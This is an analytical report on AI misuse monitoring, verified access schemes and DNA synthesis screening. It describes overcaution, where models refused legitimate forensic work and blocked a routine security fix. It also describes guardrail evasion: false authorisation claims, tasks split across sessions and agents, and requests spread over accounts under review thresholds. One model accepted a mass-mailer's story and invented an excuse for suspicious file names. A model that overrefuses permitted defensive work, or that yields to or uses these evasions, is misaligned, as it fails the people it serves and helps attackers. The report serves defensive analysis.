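Many security specialists thought Anthropic had published too little. Investigators of a break-in usually release indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, so that other organisations can search their own records for them. Anthropic's report had none, so, as Murray points out, other possible victims had no way to find out whether the same group had attacked them.

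The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said that the report contained no actionable intelligence and that existing tools already detect the techniques it describes. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attack, but said defenders still didn't know which tasks AI had actually sped up or how often people had to step in. Klein answered in CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and others that have agreements with it. This helps those partners, but not a small manufacturer that isn't one of them.

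Anthropic also hasn't published how long the group was active before it was detected, or whether a program or an analyst noticed it first. Without these facts, outsiders can't judge how well the monitoring worked. A system that catches a campaign on its second day is much better than one that takes two months, but with either one, a company could truthfully report that it had detected and disrupted the campaign.

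Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a state-backed group would use a closely watched American model when it could have used a private one. She suspected the group wanted people to notice. If so, the case is weak evidence that monitoring would catch a group that was trying to hide.

Anthropic has since become more open. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes indicators for several of the groups it describes.

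### What attackers' own logs contain

A provider sees only the traffic to its own models. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, collected prompt records from coding tools made by several companies. These tools store the records on the computers that run them, and Talos obtained them from attackers who had left them unprotected.

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) concludes that guardrails gave little protection. Most of the attackers used no sophisticated jailbreak. They often just claimed to have permission, and the model accepted the claim. Others split risky work across several sessions. In one operation, more than a dozen specialised agents each handled a narrow part of an attack, and none had the full objective. The operators broke into several organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that a model had objected.

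Another attacker was building a tool to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic, supposedly to test the defences of a home network. The model objected repeatedly as details emerged about the devices involved, which seem to have been nearly 2,000 Android televisions, but it had already delivered a working tool. If account monitoring had raised the alarm at that point, it would also have been too late to prevent this, although it could have led investigators to the attacker.

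The logs also contain a good example of what a human reviewer can add. A man running a bulk-mail operation wanted to send millions of people a notice about their "account" on a website. The model at first called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When he replied that the recipients were his own former users, the model accepted this and invented an explanation for file names that suggested otherwise. The model had judged his claim from the conversation alone, but Talos checked the website's history and found blog and forum posts from 2009 to 2011 accusing the site of harvesting people's address books.

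Outside information doesn't settle every case. One log came from an apparently legitimate researcher who used a model to find more than 40 possible flaws for a company that pays for such reports. His requests resembled an attacker's, but his instructions listed the systems he was allowed to test. For some other users, Talos couldn't tell whether a client had hired them or they had made one up to persuade the model. In several doubtful cases the model asked for proof of authorisation, but users could sometimes get past this by repeating that the work was for a bounty.

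Talos's collection can't show how often guardrails fail. People who gave up after the first refusal were less likely to leave long logs, and careful attackers may have left none. The logs also record what the model answered, but not whether the provider later closed the account.

### From a flag to a banned account

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how people and programs divide the work of finding such accounts. Classifiers check single exchanges as they happen. For possible cyberattacks and some other risks, a model also writes a short summary of each interaction, and an account's summaries are then analysed together. Anthropic calls this hierarchical summarisation. For example, an account's summaries might include "mapped a hospital's network", "tested staff passwords" and "wrote a script to copy patient records". An analyst would want to see that account even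 though no single summary proves a crime.

Summaries make it practical to check long histories, but they can omit details needed to detect misuse. If the first summary leaves out the hospital's name, the later analysis can't connect that summary with the other two.

Human analysts look for misuse that the automated systems miss. They compare an account's activity with normal use, check it against reports from other security companies, and watch hacker forums and messaging platforms. They can also connect accounts that look unrelated. Depending on what they find, Anthropic may warn the user, close the account, or share the evidence with the authorities and other companies. Anthropic also uses what the analysts learn to build new classifiers.

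Analysts can study only a small share of cases. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, or almost 8,000 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). No team could spend ten days investigating each one, so automated systems must decide nearly all of them. The total also includes bans for breaking other rules, such as using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

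### Why reviewers should look at accounts

Even a very selective classifier can give analysts too much to read. Suppose a provider handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier flags 0.05% of them, or 5,000. If the flagged exchanges include 90 of the harmful ones, only 1.8% of the flags are correct. At five minutes per flag, a reviewer would need 417 hours, or more than ten working weeks, to check them all.

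Suppose the exchanges come from 100,000 accounts with 100 exchanges each, and five attackers sent 20 harmful requests apiece. Each attacker collects about 18 flags. The 4,910 false alarms are spread over the other accounts, averaging 0.05 each. If they fall at random, only about two innocent accounts will get three or more. A provider that reviews accounts with at least three flags would open about seven, including all five attackers' accounts. Even at an hour per account, the reviews would take about seven hours.

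In practice, false alarms cluster among security professionals and biologists rather than occurring at random. If 200 such professionals have ten false alarms each, they will all cross the threshold too.

| What the reviewer examines | Cases to review | Real cases | Share that are real | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each flagged exchange | 5,000 | 90 | 1.8% | 417 hours |
| Accounts with three or more flags, false alarms at random | 7 | 5 | 71% | 7 hours |
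| The same, with 200 professionals who trigger many false alarms | 205 | 5 | 2.4% | 205 hours |

In the last row, scoring accounts halves the work but hardly improves the share of real cases. Seeing an account's whole history still helps the reviewer distinguish a hired tester from a thief. A provider that already knew who the 200 professionals were could clear most of them much faster.

Scoring accounts can also catch attackers whose single requests look almost harmless. Suppose the classifier flags only 10% of an attacker's requests instead of 90%. After 20 requests, the chance of at least three flags is about 32%. After 100 requests, it is 99.8%. This may be why a long campaign like the one in 2025 is eventually detected. But the calculation assumes the flags are independent, and a cover story that gets one request past the classifier may also work for the rest.

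Attackers can get around the threshold by using more accounts. If those in the example split their 100 requests evenly among 50 accounts, no account would have more than two flags, and the reviewer would see none of them. Providers therefore also need to group accounts that seem to belong together. However, a provider that wrongly links a customer to a criminal may ban both.

### Stolen accounts and undetected campaigns

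Attackers who use somebody else's account are even harder to find. Businesses connect their software to an AI model with an API key, a long password that identifies the paying customer. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes criminals who stole these keys from its customers and used them for further attacks. One group used a victim's key for about three weeks. A French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and media ran a month-long campaign using only stolen keys, which hid the activist's requests among the real owners' traffic.

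In these cases the account's history is mostly innocent, so the useful signal is a sudden change in behaviour. Banning the account would punish the victim. The customer can tell better than Anthropic whether its staff sent the requests, so a warning may do more good than a ban.

The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a group in China that included two university students targeted about 50 organisations. Its lead agent divided the work among many other agents and saved target lists and stolen passwords from one session to the next. Anthropic writes that the method of the 2025 espionage campaign has spread to every type of attacker it investigated. Anthropic had improved its classifiers after that campaign. This evidently didn't end the practice, though it may have made the attacks harder or shorter.

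Attacks can also move too fast for monitoring to stop them. One criminal group went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Monitoring that needs days to recognise a pattern probably can't protect the first victim of a campaign, though it can protect later ones.

Anthropic says it chose the cases because they were notable or new, not because they were typical. It found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. That could mean that the stronger safeguards on those models work, that attackers had little access to the models, or that some misuse went unnoticed. Readers can't distinguish these explanations using only a report of detected cases. Similarly, a rise in the number of cases may reflect more misuse or better detection.

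Other AI developers have the same blind spot. Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which also tracks how attackers use AI, writes in The Cipher Brief's *AI-Powered Adversaries Require AI-Driven Defenses* that the pace of change makes even the near future difficult to forecast. Each company sees mainly what happens on its own service, and attackers can move to another. When a model refused to help one of the people in Talos's logs, he switched to an uncensored model, which did the work.

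Independent collections like Talos's can be used to estimate how many attackers providers miss. If Talos gave a provider the details of 50 attackers and the provider had already banned 30 of them, its miss rate for that group would be 40%. The miss rate among all attackers would probably be higher, because people careless enough to leave their logs where others can find them are likely to be easier to catch.

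### Privacy and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

A provider has to keep requests to compare them over time. Anthropic keeps business customers' traffic on its most capable models for 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers may open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records every access.

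Many banks, law firms and healthcare companies still couldn't accept this. They had contracts for zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store prompts and replies. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers under these contracts, so it can count each customer's flags but can't go back to the conversations to see what triggered the flags.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which entered public beta on 23 November, is Anthropic's attempt at a compromise. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* and later press reports describe how it works:

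1. The customer stores its conversations in its own cloud account and encrypts them with its own keys.
2. Automated systems read a moving window of this traffic. They look for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for stolen credentials.
3. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case" for the customer. As Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, it contains no prompts or replies.
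4. The customer's security team reads the flagged conversations and reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*.

On Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the automated checks and the data never leaves its systems. Neither the cloud company's staff nor Anthropic's can read the conversations at any stage.

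| Arrangement | Who stores the conversations | Which people can read them | Who investigates a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day retention | Anthropic or the cloud company | A few approved reviewers | Anthropic |
| Older zero-retention contracts | Normally nobody on the provider's side | Normally nobody on the provider's side | Anthropic, mostly from classifier results |
| EFS with all options on | The customer | The customer's authorised staff | The customer |

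Leaving the review to the customer has advantages besides privacy. A bank's security team can ask a colleague whether a break-in test was authorised, whereas Anthropic's analysts would have to guess from the transcript. The bank's staff may also have clearance for confidential material that an outsider must not see. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a financial-sector security group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks spent months working out with Anthropic who may look at what.

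The arrangement works best when the customer is the victim, as with a stolen key or an AI agent that has exceeded its instructions. It is weaker when the misuse comes from the customer's own management, because the people who receive the flag work for the managers responsible. A busy security team may also let Safety Cases pile up. Each customer's reviewers see only their own company's conversations, so they could easily mistake one part of a campaign against 30 companies for an isolated incident.

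OpenAI is testing a similar system, Private Safety Processing, but its warnings would go to OpenAI itself. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the company would receive a narrowly defined safety signal without the prompts or replies behind it. OpenAI would then know about a problem even if the customer preferred to ignore it, but would have less evidence to act on.

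Anthropic had argued that checking each interaction separately and then discarding the data was not enough for its most capable models. Yet in September, to keep its customers, it gave eligible ones zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready. Their traffic went without the longer-term checks for almost three months.

EFS also limits what Anthropic can learn from an attack, because the company has promised not to train its models or classifiers on the stored conversations. After the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic's investigators could read what the attackers had asked Claude to do and use it to improve the classifiers. If a similar group worked through an EFS customer's account, Anthropic would depend largely on what that customer chose to report.

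## Verified access for security and biology professionals

A penetration tester, paid by a company to break into its own systems, can send a model the same request as a thief. Account monitoring may eventually distinguish the two, but a classifier that reads only the request cannot. With verified access, a provider checks who is asking and loosens some safeguards for the people who pass. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such schemes, and many defenders resent having to use them.

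### Why identical requests need outside evidence

Suppose 1,000 people ask a model, in the same words, to write an exploit for a certain kind of server. Of these, 990 are testers and 10 are attackers. A filter that reads only the request can help all of them or none. Now suppose the provider offers verification, and 900 testers and one attacker pass. If the model helps only those who passed, it serves 900 testers and one attacker. In terms of odds,

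odds of an attacker after the check = odds before × (share of attackers who pass ÷ share of testers who pass)

Here the odds are 10/990 × (0.1 ÷ 0.909), or 1 to 900, compared with 1 to 99 before the check. The drawback is that the 90 testers who failed the check or never applied don't get verified access.

When a provider verifies a security or biology professional, it relaxes its classifiers for that user. An attacker who passes verification therefore faces weaker defences than an ordinary customer. Jailbreaks don't defeat identity checks, so the two layers should otherwise miss different attackers, and multiplying their miss rates would give the chance of an attacker getting past both. Because the classifiers are relaxed after verification, the real chance is higher than that.

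Besides confirming a tester's identity, the provider also needs to know whether the server's owner has agreed to the test, which a passport doesn't show.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic first offered its strongest hacking model through a program for institutions it had vetted. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the program, Project Glasswing, began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, including large technology, security and financial firms. In June, Anthropic announced about 150 more in over 15 countries. The partners first used Mythos Preview and then Mythos 5. To use Mythos 5, they had to let Anthropic store their traffic for 30 days.

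Partners could lose access without doing anything wrong, as they did when the US government imposed export controls in June. Since October, Anthropic has been moving them into the top tier of its Cyber Verification Program, and they need no new approval for current models.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

The Cyber Verification Program (CVP) opened in April with a single level of access to less capable models. In Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval letter from September, the company told an applicant that it had adjusted the safeguards on named accounts for the uses the applicant had described. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) replaced this with three tiers on 6 October and added Mythos 5.1. The help page for the scheme, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), sets out the terms:

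| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who may apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of power grids, flight systems and similar targets | Organisations | 25 | None |

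Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. An individual who wants Defense Access shows a physical passport or other photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number.

For Red Team Access, Anthropic relies heavily on checks others have already made. A testing firm can show a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A small firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and provide a recent client reference, test report or statement of work. Anthropic asks for links to public registries and usually won't accept a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile. A criminal could build a front company that meets these conditions, but it would take a year and require a believable history, which would be easier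 for a state intelligence service.

Anthropic checks authorisation less strictly than identity. In-house red teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but Anthropic doesn't list the approvals themselves as required evidence.

Some requests stay off limits in every tier, including denial-of-service attacks, extortion and anything with a stated malicious purpose. The biology safeguards don't change either. By default, members must accept data retention and human review of automated flags. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that sells access to Claude, doesn't yet support that review, so most of its customers can't join.

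As an exception, organisations already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos models may use the programme for internal work with no retention. For these customers, Anthropic has loosened the classifiers and also given up the stored conversations that might reveal what the classifiers no longer block.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. In Anthropic's developer console, an organisation that exceeds its user limit automatically loses the special access in every workspace until it is back under the limit.

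### The Life Sciences Verification Program

Biologists have waited longer than security professionals for a verification scheme. Fable 5.1 still passes life sciences research questions to an older model. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* introduced the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. Members can use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research, while all its other safeguards stay in place. The first participants had already enrolled when the programme was introduced.

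The announcement doesn't list the evidence a biologist must supply or the conditions for losing access. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn, slow down, suspend or cut off anyone it suspects of a violation.

Authorisation is harder to apply in biology than in security, because the owner of a server can permit an attack on it, but nobody can consent on behalf of the people a pathogen might infect. A reviewer can only judge the scientist, the institution and the purpose of the work, and the purpose is the easiest of these to misstate.

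### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people who verify more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It now calls the scheme Daybreak. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but keeps the standard safeguards on the stronger Astra model. Only Daybreak Red reduces refusals on Astra and gives access to OpenAI's specialised cyber models. The newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval and accepts requests only from network addresses that OpenAI has approved.

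Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals go through a government ID check. They also need a physical security key, a small device that holds a login secret nobody can copy. Organisations fill in a form about their business and intended uses, and the person who submits it proves their identity.

OpenAI's contract with organisations limits them to legitimate, defensive and authorised work by their own staff. They may not share their credentials with outsiders and must report any suspected unauthorised use immediately. If someone uses an organisation's credentials in breach of the terms and a third party suffers losses, the organisation pays, without the usual cap on its liability. Unlike a classifier, this liability gives the organisation a financial reason to supervise its own users.

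OpenAI requires GPT-6 Cyber projects that don't retain data to use Private Safety Processing, a system that sends warnings without the conversations that prompted them. This avoids the gap in Anthropic's exception, at least for GPT-6 Cyber.

OpenAI can suspend or end an organisation's access without a refund. Individuals can lose theirs by removing the security key from their account, and must then verify their identity again. OpenAI also removed some people's access after a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not guarantee approval.

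### The cost to defenders

Security staff often work with attackers' material, which makes false alarms more likely. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers on Fable models check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A responder who asks an innocent question about a log may therefore trigger a block because the log contains an attacker's commands. Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates even for routine security tasks. It charges for some biology requests that it blocks before any answer, because false alarms are relatively rare there, but it doesn't charge for cyber requests blocked at the same point, which suggests that false alarms are more common in security work.

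The title of Bianco's (2026) essay for Cisco Talos, *The safety penalty*, is his name for the time defenders lose in this way. His main example is Hugging Face's response to the attack by OpenAI's agents in July. Its staff asked their usual cloud model to help with the forensic work, and the model refused. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), but the change delayed them. Hugging Face's business includes hosting such models, whereas many security teams would have had nothing to switch to.

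One incident isn't enough to establish how often refusals do this kind of damage. Bianco sensibly advises organisations to measure their own refusal rates and keep a second model ready. Verified access could also help, but only if a team arranges it beforehand. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals took over a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, while even the CVP's quickest tier has a target of two days.

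Applying for verified access can take more effort than a small security fix. ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer's blog post, describes asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to the engineer's own product. The model found a flaw that needed a one-line repair, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer objected to waiting days for approval, handing over a passport and accepting data retention with no promise of success. An open-weight model, GLM 5.3, confirmed the flaw and helped fix it.

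This looks like a false alarm under Anthropic's rules, since everyday secure development isn't supposed to require verification. Sending such users to the CVP makes them do extra work because of the classifier's mistake. The process can be quick, though. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher who was blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon.

Other defenders get too little access or none. Independent researchers can't apply for Anthropic's upper tiers, however skilled they are. When Mythos 5.1 came out, only a set of US organisations could use it. Daybreak isn't available in every region. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or a government could compel access, and it is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police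 customers. These are reasonable concerns about hacking tools, but hospitals in excluded countries have the same software flaws as hospitals in the US.

### How the providers answer

Anthropic's first reply is that its safeguards are improving. Claude Code users could expect the cyber safeguards to interrupt them about 60% less often per session on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5. Part of that drop came from the looser rule on searching source code, so the figure overstates how much better the classifiers became at telling good requests from bad.

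The company also offers customers some of the stronger model's benefits without giving them direct access to it. Its Claude Security product uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and propose repairs, which a person then reviews. This would suit the blogger better than an identity check, but it wouldn't have helped Hugging Face investigate a break-in.

Hoodline's *Claude Cash Blitz* (2026) reports that Anthropic has set aside up to $15 million in usage credits for smaller state, local, tribal and territorial governments, with awards of up to $100,000 each. That would fund at most 150 awards of the full amount. Anthropic also says it is working with the US government to admit more organisations in the US and abroad.

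OpenAI wants to keep widening access while tightening safeguards as its models become more capable. It doesn't expect identity checks to prevent all misuse, and uses them alongside other safeguards. Mark Lambert of ArmorCode, a security software company that passed verification, told SecurityBrief US that the CVP lets the company's teams reason about attack paths in as much depth as an adversary would.

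### Attackers who never apply

A more basic objection is that attackers can avoid verification by using open-weight models, which anyone can download without proving their identity and run on a private computer without a provider monitoring them. Bianco points out that models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 refuse far less than the leading American services, and that people can remove a model's remaining safety training. State-backed groups that lost their accounts with the big providers moved to models they ran themselves. If those models are good enough, verification delays defenders while stopping hardly any attackers.

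The argument depends on how much better the restricted model is. If it completes 90% of some hacking task and the best open-weight model completes 30%, keeping an attacker out matters a great deal, but if the open-weight model completes 85%, the attacker loses almost nothing. Bianco thinks open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. The gap probably varies by task, as Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8 did in Anthropic's tests. Comparing Mythos 5 with the best open-weight models on the same tasks would be more informative.

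A small gap also reduces the harm to defenders, because they can use the open-weight model too, as both Hugging Face and the blogger did. So the objection can't rest on capability alone, and it is strongest where switching models is harder for defenders than for attackers. For example, a bank may need months to approve a new model for confidential data, while a criminal only has to download it and run it on a computer.

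Providers should keep reviewing which tasks they restrict, because once an open-weight model can do a task about as well, making professionals prove their identity for it adds little safety. Allowing Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities was a step toward this.

### A stolen account

A verified account is more valuable to steal because the thief also gets its looser safeguards. OpenAI's physical keys block the most common kind of theft, in which somebody tricks a user into revealing a password. Anthropic requires Defense Access members to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and will stop them from using API keys altogether from 15 December. A seven-day key stolen at a random moment has three and a half days left on average, whereas one criminal group used a victim's key for three weeks.

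These measures don't help if the thief controls a computer where the user is already logged in. Account monitoring would then have to catch the intruder, which is harder than usual because a red team's normal traffic resembles an attack.

### An honest firm with a malicious client

A client might hire a testing firm to break into somebody else's system. The firm's staff might be who they claim to be and believe the work is legal. Anthropic requires separate approval for client work. In the managed services it accepts, the firm's own employees operate the model and review the results, and the client never prompts the model or sees its raw output.

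This stops the client from steering the model, but a malicious client could still use the finished report to get into the network. Before it starts, the firm itself therefore has to confirm through an independent contact at the target company that the client speaks for the owner. Neither a classifier nor an account monitor is likely to catch the deception, because the traffic would look like any other test.

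### A vetted employee who turns malicious

An employee who starts misusing their access after years of honest work can still pass every access check with a real passport and a physical key. Background checks cover past conduct, and Anthropic's limits on the number of users only reduce how many people could misuse their access. The employer is best placed to catch the misuse because it can compare the systems the employee is attacking with the list of tests it has approved. Anthropic could make the same comparison only if it had the list. When the employer reviews its own employees' flagged activity, the reviewer has to be someone other than the employee or their close colleagues.

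Professional standing doesn't guarantee good intentions in biology either. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support weapons development. If a verified biologist hid such a project inside ordinary research and account monitoring missed it, the next barrier would be at the firm that receives the DNA order.

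## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

An attacker would often have to order synthetic DNA to turn a chatbot's advice into a pathogen or toxin, so the supplier has a chance to stop the project.

Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, trace the screening of synthetic DNA orders to incidents such as one in 2006, when a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequately vetting the buyer. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group, promoted common checks on orders and customers, but these checks remained largely voluntary for years.

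### From an order to a shipment

A customer orders DNA as a string of nucleotides, the four "letters" of the genetic code. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes how suppliers then combine software with human judgment. In outline, the process has four steps:

1. Software compares the order with a database of "sequences of concern", which come mainly from known pathogens and toxins. It compares both the DNA and the protein that the DNA encodes, because different DNA can produce the same protein.
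2. If the resemblance is strong enough, a trained reviewer examines the match.
3. The company checks who the customer is, whether the institution is legitimate and whether the stated research makes sense.
4. The company ships the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities.

If a supplier refuses an order without reporting it, the buyer can try another company that doesn't know about the first attempt.

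### What the reviewer adds

Suppose a university laboratory orders part of a toxin gene. Screening software can identify the toxin, but it can't determine that the laboratory has worked on an antidote for ten years and ordered a similar gene last spring. A reviewer can look up the laboratory's publications, ask for its licence and telephone its biosafety officer. The same reviewer might notice that another customer claims to represent an institute but has no laboratory and has requested delivery to a flat.

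Like reviewers at an AI company, however, this one normally sees only flagged cases. Call the software's miss rate *m*, and let *a* be the share of flagged harmful orders that the reviewer wrongly approves. Then

share of harmful orders that get through = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *a*

If the software misses 3% of hazardous orders and the reviewer wrongly approves 5% of those it flags, about 7.9% get through. Even a perfect reviewer would only reduce that to 3%.

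Checking every customer, even when the software finds no match, can lower this limit. If that check exposes half of all malicious buyers regardless of what they order, the limit falls from 3% to 1.5%, but it stays at 3% if the company checks customers only after a match. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the first stage of a 2024 US framework, which tied the customer check to flagged sequences. The policy that replaced it in November 2026 lists customer verification as a separate duty.

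### AI-redesigned proteins

The software is weak because it relies on resemblance. AI protein design tools can change much of a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its shape, and therefore perhaps its function. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025), a Microsoft-led study, tested whether such variants would get past the screening.

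Researchers used openly available design software to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, then tested them on four screening tools that DNA suppliers use. The tools' results differed widely, none was consistently reliable, and thousands of variants went undetected. After the developers updated their software, the tools flagged on average about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

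The team made none of the proteins, so "most likely to work" was a computer prediction. Many of the missed variants might do nothing, so the 3% is not the share of working toxins that would get through. A later laboratory study, which used harmless proteins as stand-ins, found evidence that the design tools it tested may not be good enough to produce proteins that still work but differ enough to get past the updated software.

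A 3% miss rate also has different consequences here than for a chatbot, because each flagged order comes with a name, a payment and a delivery address. If each order had an independent 3% chance of getting through, an attacker would need 23 orders for an even chance of at least one success, and by then suppliers would have flagged about 22. These records deter an attacker only if suppliers report flagged orders and somebody connects the reports.

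### Redesigned genes in pieces

In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), the same team then tested whether the updated tools would still detect a redesigned gene if a customer ordered it in fragments. They cut the DNA for 5,505 proteins into about 700,000 fragments of various lengths and did the same with 1,036 harmless sequences. A tool succeeded if it flagged at least one fragment of a harmful sequence.

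Two of the four tools did about as well on fragments as on whole genes, down to roughly 50 nucleotides. The third missed many harmful fragments, and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones. Newer versions of these two did better.

To capture both kinds of error in one number, the researchers used Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

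TP and TN are the numbers of harmful and harmless sequences that the tool labels correctly, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of misses. A perfect tool scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. At 50 nucleotides, the four tools scored from about 0.5 to 0.8. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless sequences, a score of 0.8 could mean 10 misses and 10 false alarms, and 0.5 could mean 25 of each, so a supplier's choice of software matters a good deal.

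The follow-up tested only redesigned proteins that at least three of the four tools had already flagged as whole sequences. The results are reassuring in that cutting up a detectable gene usually doesn't hide it, but they provide little evidence about the variants that most of the tools had missed when whole.

All four tools also become less accurate as proteins resemble natural ones less. Wittmann and colleagues think current design tools are largely unable to produce working proteins that differ enough from natural ones to defeat screening. They expect that to change, and want software that predicts a sequence's function instead of checking its resemblance to known sequences. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes starting with toxins, as the most tractable case. No such system is ready for use, and a short fragment may contain too little information to predict its function. In that case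 the supplier would need to know what else the customer had ordered, much as an AI company has to look at a whole account.

### Suppliers that don't screen, split orders and benchtop machines

Better screening software helps only if suppliers use it. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Some of the 69 are very large, and the true number is probably higher because a company can screen without advertising it. But suppliers that skip screening can charge less and deliver faster. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* describes the underlying problem, which is that the supplier bears the cost of screening while society as a whole gets the benefit.

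Suppliers that screen orders can still miss a dangerous one when a customer divides it among them. In a red-team study that Zakaria and colleagues cite, a fictitious organisation without a laboratory ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped material sufficient to reconstruct it, including 12 of the 13 IGSC members tested. Customer checks don't depend on the sequence, so they should have given suppliers a second chance to stop these orders. They evidently added little, perhaps because companies looked closely at a buyer only after a sequence match.

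If a customer splits an order among several suppliers, none of them can see the whole order. A screening service used by several suppliers could in principle compare their orders, but methods for this are at an early stage, and customers want to keep their designs secret. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a free, automated service that protects the customer's privacy and can also run on benchtop machines. A free service removes much of the objection that screening is too expensive. Its developers expect the screening to become gradually less effective as protein design advances.

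Benchtop synthesisers print DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so the supplier has no part in the process after the sale. James Diggans, a co-author of the *Science* study, points out in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that the manufacturer can still check who buys the machine. But this check cannot establish what the machine will print three years later or who will use it.

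### The rules in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, where "nucleic acid" means DNA or RNA. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the earlier framework relied mainly on suppliers to declare their own compliance. Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and verify the services that do the screening. Britain has only guidance so far, and the EU has a bill.

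| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Policy in phases, full force in October 2027 | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 | Biotech Act proposed in December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |
| Who is bound | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, who must buy from approved suppliers | Nobody | All businesses that make or sell synthetic nucleic acids in the EU |
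| Benchtop machines | Must refuse jobs that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited offline use | Included in the guidance | Must have screening functions |
| Main penalty | Loss of funding, and up to five years without eligibility | None | Up to 5% of annual global revenue |

Under the US policy, approved suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's analysis *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the screening services will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. NIST will red-team both suppliers and screening services, which is better than relying on a supplier's own word. Direct reports could help investigators connect orders from different companies,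 although fragments that no supplier or screening service flags will still go unreported.

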